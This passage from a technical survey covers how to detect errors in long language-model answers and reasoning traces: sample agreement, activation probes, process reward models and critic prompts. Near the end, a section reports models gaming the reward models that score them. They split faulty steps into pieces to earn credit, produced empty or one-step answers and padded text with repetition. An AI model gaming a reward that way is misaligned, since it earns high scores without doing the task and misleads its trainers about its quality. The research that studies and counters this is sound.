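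If all ten new answers give 1911 but the original claim gives 1915, the entropy is still 0, even though the new answers contradict the claim. A scorer that compares the new answers only with one another would miss this error. The question-based formula in Bouchard's study has this problem because it compares a first new answer only with five other new ones. One of Bakman and colleagues' methods avoids it by giving a claim the highest possible uncertainty whenever the new answer doesn't match it.

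*Graph-based* scoring collects the claims from all the samples, merges duplicates and links each claim to every response that entails it. The number of links to a claim is its basic agreement score, and the rest of the graph adds further information. *Closeness centrality*, for example, is high for a claim that is only a few steps from the others. If two claims each appear in four samples, the one whose samples contain more of the other claims will usually score higher. Zhao and colleagues' method, SeSE, groups the graph into nested clusters and estimates how hard it is to reach each claim by a random walk. Claims in the dense middle count as more certain than those at the edge.

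### How well agreement works

Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. They used two sets of prompts, one requesting biographies of 500 people and the other requesting facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote one answer per prompt and then sampled ten more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every claim and sentence against Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method.

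| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against whole samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claims, graph-based | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claims, question-based | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentences against whole samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentences, matched | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentences, question-based | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

The best claim-level AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and dataset. The basic score was always within 0.01 of the best, so the graph adds little for the extra computation. The best sentence-level AUROC across all models and datasets was 0.716. Sentences contained about five claims each, and a sample that leaves out one of them no longer entails the sentence, whether or not the sentence is true.

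Even a method with an AUROC of 0.80 rates the true claim as more doubtful than the false one in about one in five true-false pairs. The second dataset also consists of the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so the results may not hold for obscure subjects, about which models invent more.

Bouchard and colleagues found almost no gain from drawing more than five samples, both for the basic sentence and claim scores and for matched sentences. Zhao and colleagues got their best results on long answers with nine or ten samples. The method used by Zhao and colleagues draws on the structure of the whole graph, which may explain why it benefits from more samples, but neither study tested the other's scorer.

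The scores are less useful as probabilities than as rankings. A common test of calibration sorts claims into bands by score and averages the gap between the score and the share of true claims in each band. In Bouchard's study, the average gap was rarely below 0.1 for claims, and it was above 0.6 for three of the graph scores. One of those three, PageRank, scores each claim by the share of time a random walk spends on it. These shares add up to 1 across the graph, so even a claim that is certainly true gets a tiny score.

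### Why questions fail on small claims

Question-based scoring did worst on claims, and Bouchard and colleagues explain why with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The obvious question, what her profession was, has several correct answers because Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. Even a well-informed model can therefore give a different correct answer each time, which the scorer treats as doubt. Asking "Who worked as an actor?" is worse, since thousands of people did. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" allows only one correct answer, but the question already contains it.

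The full sentence, which lists all five professions, doesn't have this problem. The question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer, which the model can't infer from the question itself. This may be why question-based scoring usually worked better on sentences than on claims, although sentences are harder for the other methods. The original version of semantic entropy for long answers also used larger factual statements than Bouchard's claims and got better results.

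Better questions can recover some of the loss. Bakman and colleagues tested three ways of applying scores designed for short answers to the claims in a long one. Scoring each claim as if it answered the user's original prompt worked worst. Writing a new question for each claim helped, and having the model answer that question again helped more. Using five questions per claim was nearly always better than using one, and averaging the five scores was better than taking the highest or lowest. All the methods still did worse on these claims than on short trivia questions.

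Semantic entropy can also score claims well when the models are stronger. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a claim-level version had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for SeSE. They used GPT-5 mini to judge entailment, whereas Bouchard's team used a much smaller and older classifier, which may partly explain the difference between the studies.

### Probes on activations

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers train it on text in which they know which claims are true, then run it while the model writes. It needs no extra sampled answers, and it can flag a name as soon as the model writes it.

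Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find false entities, their term for names, dates, citations and similar details. The main difficulty was getting enough labels. They collected long answers from five open models and had Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, mark each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two as false. Entities suited this labelling because they have a fixed position in the text, whereas a claim that a model has rewritten no longer lines up with the original tokens.

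The simplest probe multiplies the activations hᵢ at token i by a list of learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

It uses a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

The training method has to allow for labels that cover more text than the error. In "born in 2002", only the last token, "02", may be wrong, but the label covers the entire phrase. Suppose the probe scores the four tokens 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. Ordinary training would penalise the first three scores heavily, with an average penalty of 1.58 across the phrase. The *span-max* loss looks only at the highest score, so its penalty is 0.11. If the phrase were true, that same 0.9 would bring a penalty of 2.30, because every token in a true entity should score low. The full formula combines the two:

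loss = (1 − ω) × (penalty on every token) + ω × (penalty on the highest score in each entity)

Training starts with ω at 0, so that the probe learns from every token, and gradually raises it to 1.

On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, this linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small additions to the model's weights, known as LoRA adapters, reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, perplexity and token entropy all scored 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the false ones and semantic entropy caught 39%. The probe also outperformed semantic entropy on medical prompts that weren't in the training data, scoring 0.91 against 0.60. The probes also detected many wrong answers to mathematics problems, even though they were trained only on labels for entities.

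Unlike a linear probe, the adapters can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues reduced this effect by penalizing any shift in the model's word probabilities. With Llama-3.1-8B, a moderate penalty kept the AUROC at 0.89 while leaving the output almost unchanged.

Probes need access to activations, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models. But a probe on one model can score text written by another if the first model reads that text. In tests across five models, this usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to judge.

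The labels are a bigger limitation. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system on paraphrased Wikipedia passages with known errors inserted. It found 729 of 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If these rates held for real answers and one entity in five were false, then out of 1,000 entities the system would correctly mark about 161 as false and wrongly mark about 126, so over 40% of its "false" labels would be wrong. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with the system on 84% of them. Since the same system labelled the test data, an AUROC of 0.90 partly measures how well the probe predicts the system's mistakes.

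Like other entity checks, the probes can also miss false relations between real things, such as "shared the chemistry prize with her husband". The labelling system sometimes marked a longer phrase containing such an error, but the method isn't designed to catch them.

A more complex probe might do better. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on labels that Obeso's team released. They report an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. But their accuracy figures for these probes match the AUROC figures to four decimal places, which suggests a reporting error.

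### Training a probe to predict disagreement

Zhang and colleagues' method, SpanUQ, combines a probe with agreement. Sampling 20 answers every time someone asks a question is expensive, so they do it once, for training, and teach a probe to predict the result. For each claim in the original answer, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the samples that take a position:

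u = contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)

In the thorium example, two samples support the claim, one contradicts it and seven don't mention it, so u is 1/3. Leaving out samples that don't mention a claim keeps true but rarely mentioned details from being marked unreliable. It also means a label can depend on very few samples. Here it depends on three, and the false claim looks fairly reliable.

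The probe has about 25 million parameters and takes its input from three middle layers of the model. Each of its 32 slots can propose a start, an end and an uncertainty score for one span of text, so SpanUQ finds the spans as well as scoring them. The spans can overlap, as the claims in a sentence often do. SpanUQ's F1 score for finding the right spans was 0.91, compared with 0.65 for the best simple rule, a sliding window of 20 tokens.

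SpanUQ had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94 across five open models. This can't be compared with Obeso's 0.90, because SpanUQ predicts whether the model's own samples mostly contradict a claim, not whether the claim is false. Zhang and colleagues also report that SpanUQ did much better than a method based on ten samples, which scored 0.81 with Qwen3-14B. But they computed only one score per response for that method and applied it to every span, so the comparison doesn't show how SpanUQ would do against a method that measures agreement claim by claim.

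In a more informative check, five human annotators judged 2,000 spans, and their verdicts matched the labels 89% of the time. Overall, 18.6% of the spans were false, but the rate fell to 10.5% once the 20% that SpanUQ rated most uncertain were removed.

### What each method costs

Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for how much computation the sampling methods require. The table applies these formulas to an answer with 25 claims. It assumes ten samples, except for the question-based method, which uses one question and six answers per claim.

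| Method | What it needs | Extra texts to generate | Comparisons between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest Span Confidence | Token probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Claims against whole samples | Text only | 11 | 250 |
| Graph-based | Text only | 31 | About 750 |
| Question-based | Text only | 176 | 125 |
| Linear probe | Activations and labeled training data | 0 | 0 |
| SpanUQ | Activations and a separate probe for each model | 0 | 0 |

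With five samples, which Bouchard and colleagues consider enough, the basic score requires six extra texts and 125 comparisons. SpanUQ adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to process a response, and Zhang and colleagues say it is 10 to 20 times faster than sampling. However, training it takes a lot of resources because it involves 20 samples for each of about 20,000 prompts. Obeso's labels also took a lot of resources to produce, but other researchers can reuse them.

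When only a commercial model's text is available, comparing claims with five samples is a reasonable default. With an open model, a probe is faster and probably more accurate, at least for names and dates.

When Bakman and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to be confident and avoid hesitation, many scoring methods became worse at finding wrong answers to short questions. Scores from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities worsened most, while scores based on agreement across samples were less affected. Typing errors and earlier conversation made little difference to most methods. Averaging all the scores after putting them on a common scale sometimes did better than the best single method, and 100 example questions were enough to set the scale.

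### Confident errors

These methods don't help much if the model makes the same mistake every time. Sampling measures how stable the model's answers are, and false answers can be as stable as true ones. For example, Curie lived and worked in Paris, so a model could easily make the false claim that she died there in nine samples out of ten. The claim's consistency score would be 0.9, and the word "Paris" would have a high probability.

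Some of these errors come from the structure of a long answer. Fan and colleagues describe a biography in which a model gets a person's profession wrong at the start and then invents a career to match. The other samples contain a very similar story, so the false claims appear well supported. But when asked only about the profession in new conversations, the model gives a different answer each time.

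Their method, IUQ, uses this. It writes up to three questions for each claim, has the model answer them without the original text, and estimates how far the answers contradict the claim and earlier claims. A contradiction also adds some doubt to later claims, with less added to more distant ones. For biographies, the average level of contradiction ranged from 7% for GPT-4o to 32% for Mistral Small. On better-known topics, the average was 3% to 9%.

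Compared with agreement alone, adding these questions raised the average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86 on biographies and from 0.72 to 0.74 on other topics. The gain is small for the extra work, since the method generated over 31,000 answers for 235 biographies by GPT-4o. It also can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer to the separate question.

Claims that a model repeats consistently across samples are still sometimes false. In Zhang and colleagues' study, annotators judged 5.8% of spans to be false in the group where the model's samples contradicted one another least. When Bouchard and colleagues kept only the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims with the highest agreement, about 10% were still false, compared with 28% of all claims.

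These errors are also a sizeable share of the total. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that 45% of all false spans were outside the fifth that SpanUQ rated most uncertain. SpanUQ rated some of these moderately uncertain, but even among the 40% of spans it rated least uncertain, 6.3% were false.

Whether a probe can catch confident errors depends on how its training data was labelled. SpanUQ is trained on disagreement between samples, so a false claim that appears in all 20 samples gets a label of 0, and the probe learns to treat it as safe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Obeso's labels come from web searches, so a claim can count as false no matter how often the model repeats it.

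Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that this makes a difference. Their probe caught 72% of false entities and semantic entropy caught 39%, so the probe caught at least 33% that semantic entropy missed. Some of these were probably confident errors, but semantic entropy may have missed others because the questions were badly chosen.

Probes will probably catch only some confident errors. Earlier research cited by Obeso and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that correspond to whether the model can recall facts about an entity. A probe could use these to flag a made-up detail about an unfamiliar person, even if the model gives the same detail every time. But a common misconception learned from the training data might produce activations that look the same as those for a fact.

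Obeso and colleagues didn't measure confident errors separately. A direct test would measure the probe's AUROC on a mix of true and false claims that each appear in all ten samples. Every claim in that set would have a consistency score of 1, so agreement alone would do no better than guessing.

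## Training a model to score each reasoning step

Checking whether sampled answers agree suits factual answers because a second biography of Marie Curie will mention many of the same facts. But two solutions to a mathematics problem may have no steps in common, so researchers usually train a separate model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score the steps.

A typical PRM is a language model with a small classifier added. It takes the problem and the steps so far, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. The whole trace goes in at once with a marker after each step, and the classifier uses the model's activations at each marker. Language models process text from left to right, so the score for step 2 can't depend on step 3. In training, each step has a label y, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and a score of r brings this penalty:

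loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

In the egg sum, the penalty for the wrong step, 3 × 12 = 38, is 0.36 if the model's score is 0.30 and 2.30 if the score is 0.90.

Step 3 of that sum, 38 − 10 = 28, is harder to label because it follows correctly from a wrong number. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid this problem by labelling prefixes. A *prefix* is the trace up to and including a given step, and it counts as faulty if it contains any error. The four prefixes of the egg sum are sound, faulty, faulty and faulty, so nobody has to decide whether step 3 is correct on its own. The first faulty prefix ends at the first error. This works only if a faulty prefix can never become sound, so traces where the model later fixes a mistake need separate treatment.

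Step scores also give the probability that each step contains the first error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, multiply the chance that all earlier steps are correct by the chance that the step itself is wrong. If the egg steps score 0.98, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the chance that the first error is in step 2 is 0.98 × 0.70, or 0.69. The chance of no error is 0.25, and the other three steps share the remaining 0.06.

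### Human labels

People labelled the first large dataset, PRM800K, marking each step as good, neutral or bad. Lightman and colleagues trained their 2023 PRM on it. The labelling took a lot of paid work, and the dataset covers only mathematics. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, add that annotators needed just over 75% agreement with reference labels to take part, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

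Later developers often merged "neutral" with "good". Pisano and Navigli kept the three levels and trained a PRM to predict them as numbers. Their PRM had an F1 score of 60.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for an existing PRM that used the same base model but merged labels. F1 on this test is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM locates the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it finds no error in a sound one.

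### Continuing from each step

*Monte Carlo estimation* needs only the correct final answer to each problem. A language model continues the trace from a given step several times, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the correct answer. Math-Shepherd, a widely used dataset from 2024, is labeled this way.

Suppose the egg question asks how many eggs are left over after the boxes are full. The correct answer is 2, but the trace with 38 eggs leads to 4. Here are invented results for eight continuations from each step.

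| Trace up to | Correct endings | Soft label | Hard label | Step is correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trays of 12 eggs | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | yes |
| 3 × 12 = 38 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | no |
| 38 − 10 = 28 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | no |
| 28 ÷ 6 leaves 4 over | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | no |

A step's *soft label* is the share of continuations from that step that reach the correct answer. Its *hard label* is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise. In three of the continuations from step 2, the model wrote something like "wait, 3 × 12 is 36" and went on to the right answer. Step 2 therefore gets a hard label of 1 despite its multiplication error, and the first step labeled as wrong is step 4.

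Monte Carlo labeling can also mark a correct step as wrong, because the model may fail in every continuation from that step if the problem is hard.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the two kinds of mistake separately. It first uses another language model to read each continuation that reached the right answer and check whether it got there by correcting the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the egg example, this removes all three successes from step 2 and the one from step 3, so the first error is back at step 2.

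But this wouldn't help with the original question about boxes, because continuations from step 2 could reach the right answer, four, without correcting anything.

A failed continuation doesn't show whether the original step was at fault, so the second stage uses the PRM itself to correct the labels. After a first round of training, the PRM scores all the training steps again. If a score differs from the step's label by more than a threshold, it replaces the label. For example, a sound step labeled 0 but scored 0.9 would be relabeled 0.9. Xie and colleagues repeat this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

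They labelled about a million steps this way, using eight continuations and hard labels. A process reward model (PRM) trained on the raw labels had an F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench. Removing self-corrections raised the F1 to 44.3, and relabelling raised it to 57.4. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The first PRM scored this step 89 out of 100, and the final one scored it 36.

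Many labels were still wrong after the first stage. On part of PRM800K, raw Monte Carlo labels matched 61% to 67% of the human ones, depending on which model generated the continuations. Removing self-corrections raised agreement only to 67% to 71%. The second stage assumes that a large disagreement usually means a wrong label, but with this many wrong labels, the PRM may also have learned some of the mistakes it is supposed to fix.

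### Learning from the weakest step

Jia and colleagues train a PRM on final answers without generating any continuations. They assume that a trace with a wrong answer contains at least one faulty prefix and that a trace with a right answer contains none. The PRM gives each prefix a probability of being faulty, p₁ to p_T, and a formula combines these into one prediction for the trace:

p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σ exp(pⱼ/α)

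Prefixes scored as more likely to be wrong get more weight, and a lower α makes the weights more unequal. If the four egg prefixes have probabilities of 0.05, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, their plain average is 0.58. The formula gives a weighted average of 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.75 with α = 0.2. Training compares the weighted average with whether the final answer was wrong, then adjusts the prefix scores.

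Using only the highest probability failed in practice, although it seems to fit the idea of a weakest step better. The last prefix contains the whole trace, so the PRM learned to score only that prefix and gave the others a meaningless constant score. With the weighted formula, every prefix affects the result.

With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the method averaged an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method that didn't use human step labels. The improvement came from the two easier sets of problems, and the competitor did better on the two olympiad-level sets. Jia and colleagues used one of the four sets to choose α, so the method did need some step labels.

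This approach counts every prefix of a solution as sound if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is faulty. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in about half of the correct-answer solutions to their hardest problems. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving the trace labels from PRM800K's human marks. With a well-chosen α, the resulting PRM nearly matched one trained on every step label. This suggests that using final answers as an unreliable sign of sound reasoning does more harm than lacking step labels.

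### Training without correct answers

Gadetsky and colleagues get their training signal from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model, rather than from step labels or final answers. To test a guess about where the first error is, they insert a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the suspected one, then add up the log probabilities the model gives those signs.

Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.95 after step 1 of the egg sum, 0.40 after step 2, 0.80 after step 3 and 0.90 after step 4. Guessing that step 2 is the first error scores log 0.95 + log 0.60, or −0.56. Guessing that there is no error scores −1.30, so step 2 is the better guess.

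The method scores about 13 traces together, so that the earlier ones, with their guessed labels, serve as examples for the later ones. But the total score could then be high simply because all the guesses were the same, such as an error in the first step of every trace. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the guesses are "first step" or "no error". They train the PRM by reinforcement learning to make guesses with a high total score.

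The PRM's F1 on ProcessBench ranged from 40 to 58 across the four sets, compared with 27 to 50 when the same language model judged each trace separately. The PRM still found the first error in only 34% to 44% of the flawed solutions. It can also learn to accept mistakes that the language model consistently accepts, since nothing in the training data would mark them as wrong.

The unsupervised PRM chose the best of eight solutions about as well as supervised ones. Its choices were right 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for nine supervised PRMs. But this test hardly distinguishes PRMs that are good at finding errors from those that are bad at it. The team behind the Qwen models also warns that testing PRMs only by their choice of solution can be misleading.

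### Labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli get exact labels by replacing mathematics with puzzles whose rules a computer can check. They write the puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which specifies the possible actions, when each is allowed and what it changes. A planning program finds the shortest solution, and at every point along it another program tries random actions and grades them:

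| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal impossible | 0.25 |
| Means returning to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Works but isn't on a shortest route | 0.75 |
| Is on a shortest route | 1 |

In Sokoban, for example, a player can push boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them. Pushing a box into the wrong corner is legal but can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so that step would be labelled 0.25. Templates turn each action into an English sentence. This method produced 984,974 labelled steps from eleven types of puzzle without sampling from language models.

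The sentences are stilted, so Pisano and Navigli mixed them with existing data. Adding them to Math-Shepherd raised the F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0, and adding them to PRM800K raised it from 60.6 to 62.9. One of the strongest existing PRMs of this size improved only from 73.5 to 73.6. The data helped more in subjects such as biology, medicine and logic, where the average F1 for the PRM800K version rose from 27.6 to 33.5, which is still low.

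These labels are precise, but they measure usefulness as well as correctness. For example, a valid but unhelpful step gets 0.75. Someone who wanted only to flag false steps would have to separate the two.

### Writing a check before judging

The PRMs described so far give a score without an explanation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one, *GenPRM*, to write out its reasoning first. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". For the second egg step, the program could multiply 3 by 12 and print 36, which contradicts the 38 in the trace.

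The training data came from 7,500 competition problems. A larger model wrote the analyses and programs, and Zhao and colleagues discarded about half of the solutions because its judgments disagreed with the Monte Carlo labels. The 7-billion-parameter version, trained on the remaining 23,000 examples, reached an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, and 80.5 when it checked each step eight times and averaged the scores. A PRM trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately scored 60.0.

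Most of the improvement came from the written analysis. A version trained without any programs still scored 78.8 with eight checks per step. Writing these checks takes far more computation than reading one number from a classifier. Zhao and colleagues found that when the total number of tokens was tightly limited, generating more solutions and taking the most common answer worked better.

### Reaching the answer and being correct

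A Monte Carlo score estimates whether a particular model can still reach the right answer from a given point. Xie and colleagues object that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues the solution. The score does depend on this, because a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct one. Better models don't necessarily produce better labels. When a general model with 32 billion parameters wrote the continuations, the labels had an F1 of 0.55 against human labels, compared with 0.70 for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

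Zhao and colleagues respond by measuring how much a step changes the chance of success. They divide the share of correct endings after the step by the share before it, and count the step as good if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the table of egg continuations, the share falls from 0.875 to 0.375 at the wrong multiplication. The ratio is 0.43, so the step fails even though its hard label was 1. On a very hard problem, a sound step might leave the chance of success unchanged at 5%. Its ratio would be 1, so it would pass.

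This raised F1 only modestly, from 73.2 with hard labels to 75.2. A threshold of 1.0 gave 72.3. The ratio still depends on the model that writes the continuations, so a correct step could fail if it starts a method that model is bad at.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and ties the step score more closely to the final answer. Its PRM estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first after which the trace can no longer reach the right answer. The reward for the step is log(1 − h(t)), and the rewards sum to the logarithm of the trace's estimated chance of success. If h is 0.02, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05 for the four egg steps, the rewards are −0.02, −1.20, −0.11 and −0.05. Their sum, −1.38, corresponds to a 25% chance of success.

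Such a score is useful for *beam search*, in which a program repeatedly extends the most promising partial solutions and drops the others. Beam search with this score solved 64% of a set of competition problems using 100 samples per problem, compared with 60% for an ordinary PRM. When Zhang and colleagues left the location of the first wrong state out of the training, accuracy at choosing among 128 solutions dropped from 56.6% to 38.2%.

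When used to flag errors, though, the definition misses those that don't prevent the right final answer. In the original egg question, 3 × 12 = 38 still allows the right answer of four boxes, so it wouldn't count as a wrong state. The mistake is harmless in a search program, but it would mislead a reader who wants to reuse the number of eggs.

### Rewarding the correct prefix

PRMs can also help train the models whose work they score. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the text with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every step of a failed solution becomes less likely, including the correct ones.

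In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first 34% of the steps were correct. They also restarted the model from these correct beginnings on 30 competition problems. For eight problems that the model had failed 32 times in a row, at least one restart succeeded. But each problem could get up to 1,024 restarts, so the extra attempts alone may explain some of these successes.

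Their method uses a PRM only to find the first error, which it takes to be the first step with a score below 0.8. Every token in a correct solution gets a value of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method then subtracts the average value for the group of solutions.

Suppose a group contains two failed solutions, each with its first error exactly halfway through. The average value is 0.25, so training encourages the first half of each solution (+0.25) and discourages the second half (−0.25). If training rewarded only final answers, both solutions would get 0 throughout, and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

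Across eight mathematics tests, the method raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points over final-answer rewards, depending on the model. Adding the average PRM score to the final-answer reward made all three models worse than using the final-answer reward alone. These scores seem more reliable for locating an error than for measuring quality.

The model also learned to exploit the new reward. The system identified steps by labels such as "Step 3", so the model could split one large faulty step into several small ones and get credit for the pieces before the error. Its solutions became long and fragmented. Liu and colleagues reduced this by giving no reward for the last part of the correct prefix, a stretch as long as the question. They chose that length because it worked best in their tests, and they don't expect it to be best everywhere.

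### Reward hacking

Splitting steps is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets higher rewards without doing the task better. When Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary PRM as the only reward, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The model had learned to write long, repetitive text. They didn't see this with their own PRM, whose rewards are tied to the final answer.

Gadetsky and colleagues compared a supervised PRM with their unsupervised one, using the same base model and traces. They trained three models with each PRM and repeated every run three times. With the supervised PRM, all three models eventually produced empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. One model collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds of training. With the unsupervised PRM, the two models specialised in mathematics finished training without signs of reward hacking.

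The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, did hack the unsupervised PRM, but later and in a different way. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must be either 3 or −3, and the PRM scored this 0.99. The training method set the reward close to the lowest step score in a response, so a single high-scoring step could get a higher reward than a full solution with one low-scoring step. Because the opening step was correct, even a PRM that caught every error would have scored it highly.

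To learn why the two PRMs failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third by the ordinary supervised method, but with labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, Qwen2.5-7B no longer gave empty responses but wrote its entire solution as a single step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method. Checking final answers on 10% of the problems didn't reliably prevent hacking either, and in one run with the supervised PRM, it started earlier with those checks than without them.

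## Locating the first wrong step without training a scorer

A general language model can search a trace for its first error without step labels or extra training. Researchers call a model in this role a *critic*. Critics are easy to set up and can explain why they flagged a step, but their results depend on how much of the trace they read at once and how the prompt defines an error.

### Whole trace or one step at a time

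In whole-trace critique, the model receives the problem and all the numbered steps, and returns the number of the first wrong one. The prompt in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) instructs it to stop at the first step it can't justify from the problem and the steps it has already verified. The basic version is for traces whose answer is known to be wrong, so the model has to give a step number. Another version, for traces only suspected of containing an error, also allows the answer 0, for no error.

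In stepwise critique, the model sees the trace up to one step, judges that step and moves on if it finds nothing wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of failed runs by teams of AI agents, gives formulas for the number of tokens each method has to process. If the instructions take C tokens and each of n steps takes T, the totals are:

whole trace: C + nT

stepwise: iC + T × i(i + 1)/2

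where i is the step at which the stepwise critic stops. For a sound trace of 12 steps, with 500 tokens of instructions and 100 per step, whole-trace critique processes 1,700 tokens and stepwise critique processes 13,800. Binary search, in which the critic repeatedly picks the half that contains the error, takes about 4,250.

Stepwise critique also has more chances to raise a false alarm. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) treats a solution as correct only if every step passes, so one mistaken rejection is enough to fail it. If a critic wrongly rejects a sound step with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, it flags a sound trace of n steps with probability

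1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a critic wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 46% of correct 12-step traces and 87% of correct 40-step traces. Keeping the figure for 12-step traces at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% per step. Real mistakes aren't independent, however. A critic that misunderstands a symbol may reject several steps of the same trace, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer traces and brings the 12-step figure below 46%.

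*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency in a test of three prompts on olympiad-level proofs. The prompt that required strict step-by-step grading made critics reject more correct proofs. With GPT-5.2, it reduced balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct proofs accepted and wrong proofs rejected) by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that critics grading this way may overlook parts of the proof that resolve an apparent problem elsewhere. The critics could still see the whole proof, so the instructions alone seem to have made them too strict.

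Critics that read the whole reasoning trace can miss errors. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 82% of the steps that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged in olympiad solutions were wrong, but the model flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

Neither binary search nor whole-trace critique is best for every model. *CatchBench* (2026) compared prompts on 126 logs of failed agent runs. Switching from whole-trace critique to binary search raised one Mistral model's accuracy from 0.135 to 0.214 but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.349 to 0.127. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini each had the same accuracy with both methods, but the methods chose the same step in only about half the runs.

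In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), a critic checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks, and obviously bad proofs need only one.

### Where an error enters and where it shows

This invented trace extends the earlier Hubble example, in which the model gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990:

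1. Hubble launched in 1992.
2. Astronauts first repaired it in 1993, after more than three years in orbit.
3. In 2025 it is 2025 − 1992 = 33 years old.

A critic that lacks the real date might accept step 1 and then reject step 2, because 1993 is only a year after 1992. But step 2 is true. The error is in step 1 and becomes apparent at step 2, so rewriting the trace from step 2 onwards will keep the wrong date.

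In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models identify the first error in their own failed solutions and start again from just before it. Restarts from an error-free prefix succeeded nearly twice as often as restarts from a prefix that still contained an error.

*FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in agents' logs, sorts suspect steps into four roles. A root cause introduces the decisive error, a propagation step carries it into later reasoning, a symptom reflects it without affecting what follows, and a contributing step affects the run but isn't enough to make it fail. In the Hubble trace, step 1 is the root cause and step 3 is a propagation step. Step 2 fits none of the roles, because it looks wrong only when compared with step 1.

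### Progression-aware Reasoning Origin

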